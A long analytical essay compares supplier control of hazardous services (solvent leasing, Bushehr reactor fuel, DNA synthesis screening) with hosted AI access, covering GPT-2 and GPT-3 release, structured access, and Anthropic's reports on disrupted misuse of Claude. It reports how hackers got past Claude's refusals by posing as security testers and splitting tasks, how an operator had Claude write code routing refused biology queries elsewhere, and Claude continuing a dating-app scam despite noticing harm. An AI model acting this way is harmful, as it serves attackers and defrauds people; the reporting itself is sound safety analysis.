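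If people expect others to behave badly, one customer's misconduct may encourage the next customer's. Schaefers, Wittkowski and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Contagious Effects of Customer Misbehavior in Access-Based Services*. In these services, such as car sharing and clothes rental, customers use the same item one after another and the company remains the owner. Most misconduct happens when nobody else is present, and the next customer sees only the results, such as rubbish left in a car.

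In two online experiments, signs that an earlier customer had misbehaved made participants more inclined to misbehave themselves. The researchers traced this to social norms: participants who saw a mess inferred that other customers generally behaved this way. The effect was weaker when the product had a stronger brand, and when its owner was less anonymous, so that there seemed to be somebody who would bear the damage.

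The third experiment, run in the field, was designed to make customers feel part of a community. This reversed the effect, and customers became more likely to clear up what an earlier user had left behind. The result is the most encouraging of the three, and it is stronger evidence than the online experiments, which recorded only what people said they would do. Still, clearing away rubbish is a small favour, and a sense of community may do less to stop someone who gains from breaking the rules.

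The experiment on anonymity varied how much customers knew about the owner, so it does not show whether checking customers' identities improves their behavior. Identity checks may well help, since a company needs to know who a driver is to fine them, but the evidence for that has to come from other sources.

This kind of contagion probably matters less for a hosted AI model than for a car, because one customer's fraud leaves no mess for the next customer to find. Users can still learn about each other's misconduct online, and a forum full of successful tricks could also make misconduct seem normal to newcomers.

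### Looking after the product and protecting other people

Airlines and car-sharing customers both pay for use, but only airlines have a strong reason of their own to protect the product. Rolls-Royce also knows exactly who its customers are. The reliability study included only 62, and an airline that wants to replace its engine supplier has few large manufacturers to choose from. A car-sharing company has far more customers. It normally knows who booked a car but may not be able to tell which of several drivers damaged it. The drivers don't know one another and can often switch to a competitor or take a taxi.

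A company that sells access to an AI model over the internet is closer to the car-sharing company in this respect. It may have millions of customers, and some of them open accounts under false names. A few large business clients may resemble airlines, with long contracts and a reputation to lose, but their good behaviour is weak evidence of how the other customers behave.

The engine contract aligns the provider with the customer better than car sharing does, but only on the care of the engine. Taking care of the product often protects other people too. Passengers are safer when engines do not fail, and a driver who is gentle with a shared car is probably less likely to hit a cyclist. But this protection is a by-product, so it does not extend to harms that leave the product undamaged.

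An aircraft that smuggles weapons wears out its engines no faster than one that carries ordinary cargo, and a shared car used in a robbery may come back undamaged. If Rolls-Royce profits from every hour its engines fly, it even has a small financial reason to want the smuggling flights to continue. It may refuse such a customer because of sanctions law, its reputation or its managers' principles, but those reasons don't come from charging by the hour.

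The gap is wider for AI, because a model does not wear out. A customer who uses a hosted model to write phishing emails costs the developer no more than one who writes the same number of honest emails, and pays the same price. Rough use raises an engine maker's repair bill, which gives it a reason to investigate, but a developer gets no such bill when a customer defraud someone. Unless victims, regulators or the public make the developer bear some of the loss, it needs a reason beyond the sale itself to look for the fraud.

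## Chemicals, reactor fuel and made-to-order DNA: dangerous goods offered as services

Industrial solvents, spent nuclear fuel and the DNA of some viruses are hazardous in themselves, while a jet engine or a shared car mostly endangers people when a part fails or somebody drives badly. Suppliers of these three materials have found ways to sell a service while keeping some control over the material. Their services are closer precedents than engines or cars for hosted AI models, which can also do harm through what they produce.

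### Paying per part cleaned

A factory that makes car parts needs solvent to degrease them. Normally it buys the solvent by the litre, so the supplier earns more when the factory uses more. Under chemical leasing, the factory pays for each part cleaned or, for a coating, the area covered. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) describes this in *About the Model* as selling the chemical's performance instead of a quantity. It has promoted the idea since the early 2000s, as have Austria, Germany and Switzerland, according to the OECD's *Economic features of chemical leasing*.

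Suppose a factory cleans a million parts a year with 10,000 litres of solvent (the numbers here are invented). The supplier pays €3 a litre and charges €5, so it earns €20,000. If a better process cuts consumption to 6,000 litres, the supplier's profit falls to €12,000. If the factory instead pays 5 cents per part, its annual bill is still €50,000, but the supplier now bears the cost of the solvent, so the same cut raises its profit to €32,000. The supplier can also share the gain by charging 4.5 cents per part, which earns it €27,000 and saves the factory €5,000.

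A factory that pays for its own solvent has a reason to use less of it, but may not know how. UNIDO's *Chemical Leasing within industrial and service sector cleaning operations* (2021) focuses on cleaning because it is essential work that is often outside the user's main expertise. The supplier usually knows more about cleaning, and being paid per part cleaned gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

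Contracts differ over who handles the chemical. Under UNIDO's definition, the supplier's responsibility may cover the chemical's entire life cycle, including collecting the used solvent and recycling or disposing of it. A supplier with that duty pays for the waste as well as the fresh solvent. It also has to know how many parts the solvent cleaned. Schwager (2020), who coordinates UNIDO's programme, advises suppliers to verify the number a factory reports. The advice concerns billing, but the same records could reveal a large loss of solvent, because cleaning a known number of parts takes a fairly predictable amount.

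UNIDO's programme covers chemicals as varied as printing ink, glue and water treatment agents, and its evidence consists largely of case studies. Schwager recommends comparing each company's current figures with a baseline from before the contract. This can show that solvent use fell, but not why, because a factory that signs a leasing contract may also buy a new cleaning machine that would have saved solvent under any contract. The partners take the measurements themselves, and companies that expect small savings have little reason to take part. The 2021 study also set out partly to give examples of the model's environmental impact, which favours successful projects. Consumption plausibly falls, since the supplier profits from the reduction, but these studies are a poor guide to how much it would fall in an average factory.

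Using less of a chemical is also not always safer. A more toxic solvent might clean the same parts with fewer litres, and a supplier paid only by the part would have an incentive to choose it. The arrangement also does little to prevent deliberate harm. A worker who wanted to poison somebody could take a bottle home, and the loss would barely show in the supplier's records.

### Reactor fuel with a return clause

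On 27 February 2005, Russia and Iran signed an agreement to fuel the reactor that Russia was building near Bushehr, Iran. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia would supply the fuel for ten years and Iran would return it after use. Nuclear Engineering International put the amount at about 100 tonnes and noted that Iran would pay for the return.

The return clause was meant to keep Iran from extracting plutonium from the spent fuel. While a reactor runs, some of the uranium in its fuel turns into plutonium, which can be used in nuclear weapons once it is separated from the spent fuel. This separation is called reprocessing. If the spent fuel goes back to Russia, Iran has nothing to reprocess. US officials had said in 2002 that they would drop their public objections to the reactor if Russia took steps such as this one, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia, Iran Sign Deal to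 Fuel Bushehr Reactor*. Iran resisted the clause for years. But Russia's atomic energy ministry had said it would deliver no fuel until Iran agreed, as the environmental group Bellona reported.

The clause leaves a gap of several years, because spent fuel has to cool at the plant before anyone can transport it. Bellona put the cooling time at up to three years, which it considered ample time to extract plutonium. Other barriers have to protect the fuel in the meantime. Iran had no known reprocessing plant, although it had carried out related experiments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would also monitor the reactor, and its inspectors were needed to establish that the fuel Russia had a contractual right to was still there.

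Take-back does not block the other main route to a bomb, enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A power reactor needs a few per cent and a weapon about 90%, and the same kind of centrifuge can produce both. A country that enriches its own uranium can therefore build a weapon without using its reactor's fuel.

Observers recognized this at the time. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia fuels Iran's atomic bid*, experts and diplomats said that the agreement added new safeguards, but that Iran's own efforts were a more likely source of a weapons capability. Digges (2005) called the return of the fuel "somewhat academic" after Iran announced in 2003 that it intended to revive its uranium mining. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%.

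Russia's atomic energy ministry had promised Iran the missing equipment, a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium, in a secret protocol to the reactor contract of January 1995, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Russian Nuclear Exports to Iran*. Russia did not promise to limit its cooperation to the reactor, its fuel and training until the United States protested.

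The buyer's main objection to such an agreement is dependence, because a supplier can shut down a power station by withholding fuel. The first fuel reached Bushehr in December 2007, after months of delays to the project. World Nuclear News' *Russia delivers nuclear fuel to Iranian reactor* reports that Russia blamed late payments and Iran blamed Western pressure. Either way, Iran had to wait for Russia. The owner of the power plant in Hart's example has the same worry about the coal mine that supplies it.

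A delay like this gives a country a respectable reason to make its own fuel, and outsiders can't easily tell that reason from a plan to build weapons, because both require centrifuges. The supplier enforces the return clause by threatening to withhold fuel, but each time it carries out the threat, it gives the buyer more reason to look for a substitute.

### Ordering DNA from a company

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides. The order of these units is its sequence. A laboratory can order a piece of DNA by sending its sequence as a text file to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. The customer doesn't operate the synthesis machine, so this is a result-oriented service in Tukker's classification. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compared this service to AI models that people can use but not download.

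The same service could supply material for a dangerous virus. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). That year a US advisory board recommended focusing on the point where a digital sequence becomes physical material. Companies began screening orders in the late 2000s. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, wrote common rules, partly to stop customers from trying one company after another until one agreed to sell.

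Software first compares the ordered sequence with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. The company also checks who the customer is. If an order raises concern, staff ask the customer to justify it and can refuse it or report it to the authorities. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes the British guidance of October 2024, under which customers have to declare sequences of concern when they order. Providers verify identity on every order and ask customers to update their information every 18 months. For sequences from some regulated organisms, the customer must prove it has legal permission to obtain them.

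Screening produces false alarms and misses, and companies disagree about which sequences are dangerous. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 36 of 38 providers, including 12 of 13 consortium members, filled worrying orders from a fictitious organisation.

A customer whom one company refuses can also try another. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Yet Carter wrote in *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* that nearly all synthetic DNA comes from centralized providers who screen their customers. Both can be right if the big companies screen and hundreds of small ones either don't or don't say so. The share of DNA sold by companies that screen is the better measure of how many orders are checked, but the number of sellers that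 don't screen matters more to a determined attacker, who needs only one. Sellers that don't screen can also charge less and deliver faster.

### Moving production to the buyer

A benchtop synthesizer prints DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company has to see the order. The French company DNA Script makes one that produces short strands within hours. In March 2026 it announced distributors for Latin America, Japan and South Korea, and Labmate Online's *New partnerships expand access to on-demand DNA synthesis* (2026) listed reduced reliance on overseas suppliers among the benefits. Honest laboratories have good reasons to want that independence, but it also removes a DNA supplier's chance to refuse an order.

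The manufacturer can regain some control by building in a lock that lets the machine print only what a screening service has approved. As with John Deere's software locks, a skilled owner may be able to defeat it.

### Screening rules in late 2026

The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, replacing a 2024 framework. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorized, apart from limited offline use.

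The biggest change from 2024 is outside verification, since suppliers used to vouch largely for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, will write the standards, verify the screening services and test them with simulated attacks. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

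Little of this applies yet, because the policy comes into force in stages and takes full effect in October 2027. On 30 November 2026, CITI Program was still advising research organisations, in *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, on how to prepare for the purchasing deadlines.

The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals that take no federal research money, and it applies only to newly sold machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, relays a warning from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that people could misuse the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins but does not require them to. Drew Endy of Stanford University called verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do the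 work.

Other countries have done less. Britain's screening guidance is voluntary. The European Union has proposed mandatory screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global annual revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to adopt the law in 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national screening policy, although large Chinese providers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium.

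A rule in one large market can still affect sellers elsewhere. US buyers make roughly 30–40% of purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign companies would have to follow US rules to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins therefore think regulating the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. A rule that covers only federally funded buyers reaches fewer orders, but two bills in Congress could extend screening to the private sector.

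### Goods that run out and goods that can be copied

A factory that steals solvent has to keep stealing it, because solvent gets used up. Reactor fuel changes in use but can still be counted. If 100 tonnes go in and 90 come back, inspectors know that ten tonnes are missing, and whoever took them cannot turn them into twenty. Suppliers and inspectors can therefore learn a good deal from counting stock.

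A stock count can't detect that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original stays in place. Shevlane adds that a developer who shares the weights with a chosen group can't be sure its members won't pass them on.

DNA has some features of both. The sequence is text, so anyone can copy it. Making the molecule for the first time takes equipment, but laboratories routinely multiply DNA, so one delivery can be enough. Each approved order therefore matters more than a delivery of solvent, because the supplier cannot limit the customer's stock by refusing the next order.

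The DNA company also has no secret to protect. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the US health department, lists the open availability of genetic sequence data as a concern. The company controls the step from sequence data to physical DNA, and it loses that control when customers get their own synthesizers. The host of an AI model, by contrast, has a secret: the model's weights. Computers that can run the model are available to buy or rent, so the host's position depends mostly on keeping the weights secret. Once the weights are out, the host is in a similar position to a DNA company whose customers all own synthesizers.

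### When the supplier's control reduced the hazard

Supplier control had its best chance of working with the plutonium at Bushehr. The fuel could go back to Russia, and Iran had no obvious second supplier for a Russian-built reactor. The customer was a single, known government, and independent inspectors could check the stock. Even so, the control covered only one material, and the more serious danger came from equipment outside the contract.

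Chemical leasing also has an identified customer and a product that the supplier can often take back. It needs little outside inspection because both parties save money when they waste less. Neither gains from preventing a poisoning, so these contracts would need inspectors if deliberate harm were the main concern.

DNA companies can identify their customers, but they cannot recover what they ship, and they have hundreds of competitors. Screening probably stops careless and unskilled buyers more often than skilled ones who are willing to shop around. AI hosts have an advantage because they keep the model weights, but they cannot recall a harmful answer any more than a DNA company can recall DNA it has shipped.

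Suppliers need inspecting as well as customers. Russia's atomic energy ministry was prepared to sell Iran the centrifuges until American protests stopped the sale. Most of the DNA companies in the test filled the worrying orders, and this gap in screening came to light only because researchers posed as a customer.

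## GPT-3: the first large language model sold only as access

In February 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced a language model called GPT-2. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, so it can continue almost any passage a user gives it. OpenAI declined to publish GPT-2's weights, explaining in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It published a much smaller version instead. Sixteen months later it offered customers access to a successor, GPT-3, over the internet but kept the weights.

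### GPT-2: delaying the release

The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, roughly the same thing as weights. OpenAI released a version with 124 million in February 2019, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August, and published the full model in November. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI didn't start calling this a "staged release" until May.

Between stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI and its research partners looked for signs of harm. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI took this as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

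By then others had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. The same month, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the students had no experience with language models and that the computing cost about $50,000 at cloud prices.

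OpenAI had acknowledged at the start that others could reproduce its results, and hoped mainly that a delay would give researchers time to discuss the risks. It gave them about six months. But OpenAI could not see how people used the versions it had published, or take them back.

Shevlane points out that holding back the larger versions was also a crude way to prevent harm, because the smaller ones were worse at everything. Researchers at Microsoft tried something more selective with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by publishing the model without the code that produces text from it. But anyone who found substitute code online had the whole chatbot, including the offensive replies.

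### GPT-3's rules

OpenAI opened its programming interface to a limited group of customers in June 2020. Outside developers could build applications on GPT-3 that sent each user's text to OpenAI's servers and received the continuation. That September, Microsoft separately licensed GPT-3 for use in its own products.

OpenAI approved both the customers and their planned uses (OpenAI, 2020). Before an application went live, its developer had to explain who would use it, how open-ended it was and how the developer would deal with misuse. On its review form, OpenAI promised an approval, further questions or a refusal, typically within two business days.

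OpenAI's rules classed some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and prohibited others, such as spam. OpenAI judged the rest, including social media posts, case by case. It worried most about applications that produced unlimited text from any prompt. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have passed. Its developer could keep it on topic by placing a few sample questions and answers before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declined to discuss a presidential election. OpenAI could read these prompts, so it could in theory notice if the developer later dropped the restriction.

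OpenAI also limited how much and how fast customers could use the model, and cut off those it caught breaking the rules. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it reported stopping hundreds of actors who had tried to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected, or not expected to be common, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had been more worried about political disinformation, and had capped the length of GPT-3's answers partly for that reason. A pilot study found that such caps had little effect on violations.

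These discoveries are good evidence that hosting helps a developer see misuse. With GPT-2, OpenAI had to look for misuse from outside and found little. The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-3 was more capable and therefore more useful to spammers. OpenAI also gave no estimate of the misuse it missed, so we can't tell from "hundreds" what share of harmful use it blocked.

Over time OpenAI vetted its customers less in advance. In November 2021 it ended the waiting list, saying that its safeguards had improved, but it still reviewed applications before they went live (OpenAI, 2021). According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), from October 2022 developers could launch without waiting for approval, and from November 2022 they no longer had to register their applications. OpenAI relied instead on automated and manual monitoring. It kept the weights throughout, so a company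 can keep a model hosted-only without vetting its customers in advance.

### Why OpenAI chose an interface

OpenAI gave both commercial and safety reasons for selling only access. Income from the interface would help pay for its research, including its safety work. The models were also expensive to run, and OpenAI hoped that hosting them would make them available to smaller businesses. On safety, it said that it could not predict how people would use the models, but that it could adjust access if a use proved harmful, which is an example of what Grossman and Hart call residual rights.

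OpenAI could have published the weights and still hosted the model for businesses that couldn't afford the computers to run it, so only safety and the need for income explain why it kept them private. The need for income alone might have been enough. The early reviews are better evidence that OpenAI cared about safety than its decision to keep the weights, because turning away a paying customer costs money, though a scandal would have too.

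### Structured access

Shevlane used GPT-3 as an early example in his theory of structured access, which explains why an interface can control use better than a staged release. A model is both information and a tool. As information, it is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on. As a tool, it can write an essay or sort social media posts once a suitable computer runs it. Publishing the file gives people both, while an interface lets them use the tool within limits the developer sets, without giving them the file.

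Publishing only some information works well for facts, as when a hospital discloses part of a patient's records. It works badly for technology, because people who know enough to use a technology at all can also use it for harm.

Shevlane therefore proposes two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the software, such as with a filter, or into its own procedures. To keep a model from giving medical diagnoses, the developer could remove medical text from the training data or refuse customers who want diagnoses.

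A developer's limits on use last only if it also controls modification and reproduction of the model. Otherwise, someone with the weights can retrain the model to do what the developer had prevented, and someone with the training code and data can build a version without the limits.

Developers can try to apply both sets of controls to software on a user's own computer. Researchers have designed models that stop working properly if anyone changes the weights, and models that need a secret key. A licence can also expire. But the user has the file and plenty of time to attack it, just as the researcher had with the John Deere consoles, and the developer cannot watch what happens. Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle. Such controls may still be necessary in a self-driving car, which can't count on an internet connection.

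Hosting makes all of these controls easier because the user has no file to alter and every request passes through the developer's servers. The developer can check who is asking, refuse some requests, and change the rules the next day. It can also make approved modifications for a customer by fine-tuning the model on its own servers.

### More than two ways to release a model

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged AI model releases on a scale with six levels, whereas people often describe models as either open or closed. The examples below show how developers first released each model.

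| Level | Who can run the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only the developer | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Varies with each stage | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | The developer, for users of an app or website | Midjourney |
| Programming interface | The developer, for customers' software | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The same, with the training data and code also available | BLOOM |

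Gating a release (limiting it to selected people) is a separate decision. OpenAI gated GPT-3's interface in 2020 and opened it to developers in supported countries in late 2021. A model's developer can also gate a download, though less reliably.

The scale is useful, but it combines when people get a model ("staged") with where it runs ("hosted" and "downloadable"). A staged release can begin with hosting and end with a download. Stability AI planned this for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days after hosting began. Developers give up the most control when they move from offering a programming interface to offering a download.

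People who can download a model may still be unable to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculated in *Beyond Release* (2025) that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally required at least eight Nvidia chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of the servers. Most individuals can't afford that. But users can rent the chips, and smaller models run on a personal computer, so the expense restricts use less effectively than the developer's own controls.

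### Copying a model through its answers

Shevlane also foresaw the threat of distillation and suggested limiting the number of requests each user could make. Later campaigns showed he was right about the danger, but how well the limit works depends on how easily a copier can open more accounts.

Suppose that copying a model takes *N* answers, each account can obtain *q* answers a day, and the copier has *k* accounts. Copying then takes

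days needed = *N*/(*kq*).

Suppose a copier needs 10 million answers and each account is limited to 1,000 a day. One account would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years, but a thousand accounts would take ten days. Halving the quota would double that to 20 days, but it would also inconvenience honest customers, and the copier could get back to ten days by opening another thousand accounts. Quotas therefore work only if the provider can tell when many accounts belong to the same person.

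OpenAI's rules of 20 November 2026 add a contractual barrier. Businesses need OpenAI's approval to resell direct access to its models. Customers may not train substitutes on the models' outputs, or use the models to score or select training material for substitutes. OpenAI says it restricts this because training on outputs can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. The risk is real, but the restriction also protects OpenAI from competitors, as United Shoe's leases once protected United Shoe.

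### Who decides who gets access

One objection to structured access is that it gives companies too much power. They decide who may use an important technology and for what, they have a commercial interest in those decisions, and they may not have to explain them. Solaiman adds that the largest developers are mostly in Western countries but impose their judgments on users everywhere. For example, cultures disagree about sexual content, so a filter for it has to favor some cultures' views over others.

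Shevlane replies that companies need not make these decisions alone. Governments could set rules for access, as they do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to minors. Another possibility is a shared hosting service, a "GitHub for structured access", whose experts would decide how people could use models from many developers. It would also help university laboratories that can't afford to host their own models.

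He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power. Publishing lets everyone use the model but gives them no say in how others use it. Some technologies mainly help people who already have authority. An employee can't use workplace surveillance software on the boss, for example.

The case for regulation is convincing because a government can supervise a few hosts more easily than millions of downloaded copies. But the possibility of regulation doesn't make a company accountable today. OpenAI's current rules let it withhold access whenever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, and a customer who disagrees can appeal to OpenAI. By contrast, after 1953 United Shoe had to justify a refusal in court. A shared hosting service would also put many developers' weights in one place for thieves to target.

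The surveillance example is less persuasive, because it isn't typical of AI models. A model that translates letters or writes software can help people with little power, and a downloaded copy keeps working even if the host raises its prices or closes their accounts. Shevlane considers the question complex and only sketches an answer.

### Access for outside researchers

Independent researchers lose more than most users when a developer keeps the weights. If the weights are published, researchers can study the model's inner workings, repeat an experiment years later and test whatever they like. GPT-3's academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants by September 2020 but admitted very few researchers at first. A hosted model can also change during a study. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists updates that invalidate earlier results and providers that substitute weaker models without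 notice when their servers are busy.

This is a safety problem as well as an academic one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) argues that evaluations benefit from independence, so that developers don't evaluate their own models. Outside evaluators can find only what their access allows. With black-box access, they send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to different words. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal calculations and fine-tune the model.

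*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often had only black-box access and days rather than weeks to test a model. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

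Deeper access has its own risks, because an evaluator could leak what it learns about the safeguards and a thief would have more opportunities to take the weights. Shevlane suggested, as a partial solution, that researchers send their analysis tool to the developer, which would run it on the model and return the results. The researchers would then have to trust that the developer ran it properly.

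By late 2026 a few organisations could examine leading models much more closely than ordinary customers could. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. METR (2026) separately reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI automating research, and expected that any changes in the public version of Anthropic's report would match those discussed in its review.

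Such access has largely depended on the developer's consent. OpenAI's November 2026 rules let customers evaluate and benchmark its models but ban "unsolicited safety testing". A surprise test like the one that exposed the gaps in DNA screening would probably break these rules.

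## Harmful use of hosted Claude: what the provider saw and stopped

The American company Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models and sells access to them, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Its Threat Intelligence team looks for customers who use Claude to do harm, bans them and publishes some of the cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include hacking, fraud, propaganda, surveillance and weapons work. They bear on two of the four questions about retained control: whether the provider can see harmful use, and whether it can stop it.

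### Chinese espionage in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, to break into computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

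Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the hackers claimed to work for security firms and to be testing defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic eventually detected them because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and informed the authorities and some of the targets.

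The attack thus became visible only across a long series of requests. But such a pattern takes time to form, and the group launched its campaign in the meantime. Claude's mistakes also hindered the hackers. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that did not work, so they had to check its results. Hackers will have less checking to do as models become more reliable.

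### A Russian espionage group

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for a group that spied on governments, embassies and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. One of its operators speaks Russian. Anthropic's identification of the group agrees with public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, security researchers' name for hackers associated with Russian state espionage.

The team found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, scouting and live attacks, so some may have escaped harm. But the group copied email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. It was especially interested in military drones and their suppliers.

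The group used AI at every stage, from researching its targets to sorting the stolen files. Security companies normally slow hackers down by learning to recognise their malware, which forces the hackers to write something new. This group had AI agents watch for detection and rewrite the malware until security products no longer recognised it.

Anthropic does not say how long the group used Claude or what led investigators to it. For its hacking cases in general, it says it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Microsoft had already described the group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026, so a company that did not host the model could also see part of the operation.

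Without dates, outsiders cannot tell how quickly the team acted, but it clearly acted only after the group had stolen a great deal. Cutting off the group's access to Claude could not return the stolen email or disable malware already on victims' computers.

### Criminals using a victim's account

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Anthropic found several sets of suspected affiliates using Claude, each with its own tools. Some took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers.

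Some of these break-ins were very fast. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigator who read the logs the next morning could have closed the account, but it would have been too late to prevent the theft.

The affiliates also stole access to Claude. A business connects its software to the model with an access key, a long secret code, and Anthropic bills the key's owner. The affiliates found such keys in their victims' systems and used one for about three weeks. During that time they broke into a French retail chain and continued an attack on a nonprofit organisation. One affiliate also worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

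A stolen key gives a criminal free computing, something to resell, and cover, because the requests appear to come from an honest customer. A French-speaking political activist ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing his requests with those of the real owners. He got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations he was tracking.

Anthropic banned the affiliates' accounts, set up measures to detect them if they returned, and contacted governments, other companies and victims. The stolen keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's. Because this was misuse rather than weight theft, Anthropic or the keys' owners could cancel the stolen keys, a remedy that doesn't exist for a copied file of weights.

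### The dating apps

A China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 94 for each person counted. The scheme may have run for longer than the two weeks Anthropic measured.

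The studio advertised its service as entirely human and charged users to keep chatting. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and reassure users who became suspicious.

Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Claude could not see the charges or the false advertising from the conversation. In a few cases Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning, for example when a user mentioned a serious illness, but carried on. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would also have had difficulty detecting the harm, since playing a character is usually harmless.

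Most of the studio's accounts came through Chinese proxy resellers, which pass customers' requests to a model through accounts that hide who is asking. Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts. But a studio using the same instructions with a genuine business account would be harder to find.

Anthropic banned the accounts, including those of the studio's employees. It also warned Apple, Google and the other AI developers whose models the studio had used.

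Anthropic (2025) had already reported a romance-scam bot that served other scammers through the messaging app Telegram. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had also faced romance and investment fraud, in Poipet, Cambodia, and had responded similarly by banning the accounts and blocking new registrations.

### Biological research

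In the espionage, extortion and dating-app cases, investigators could at least be sure that the activity was harmful. The five biological cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm.

In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute. The proposed research would have made a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, who leads the Threat Intelligence team, did not know whether anyone meant to turn the work into a weapon.

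The blocked request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to another developer's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

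In a second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning work on bird flu in mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined this work to its weakest ones, and Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. The researcher had found a substitute among Anthropic's own models, but it was much weaker, so the filters probably still reduced the risk.

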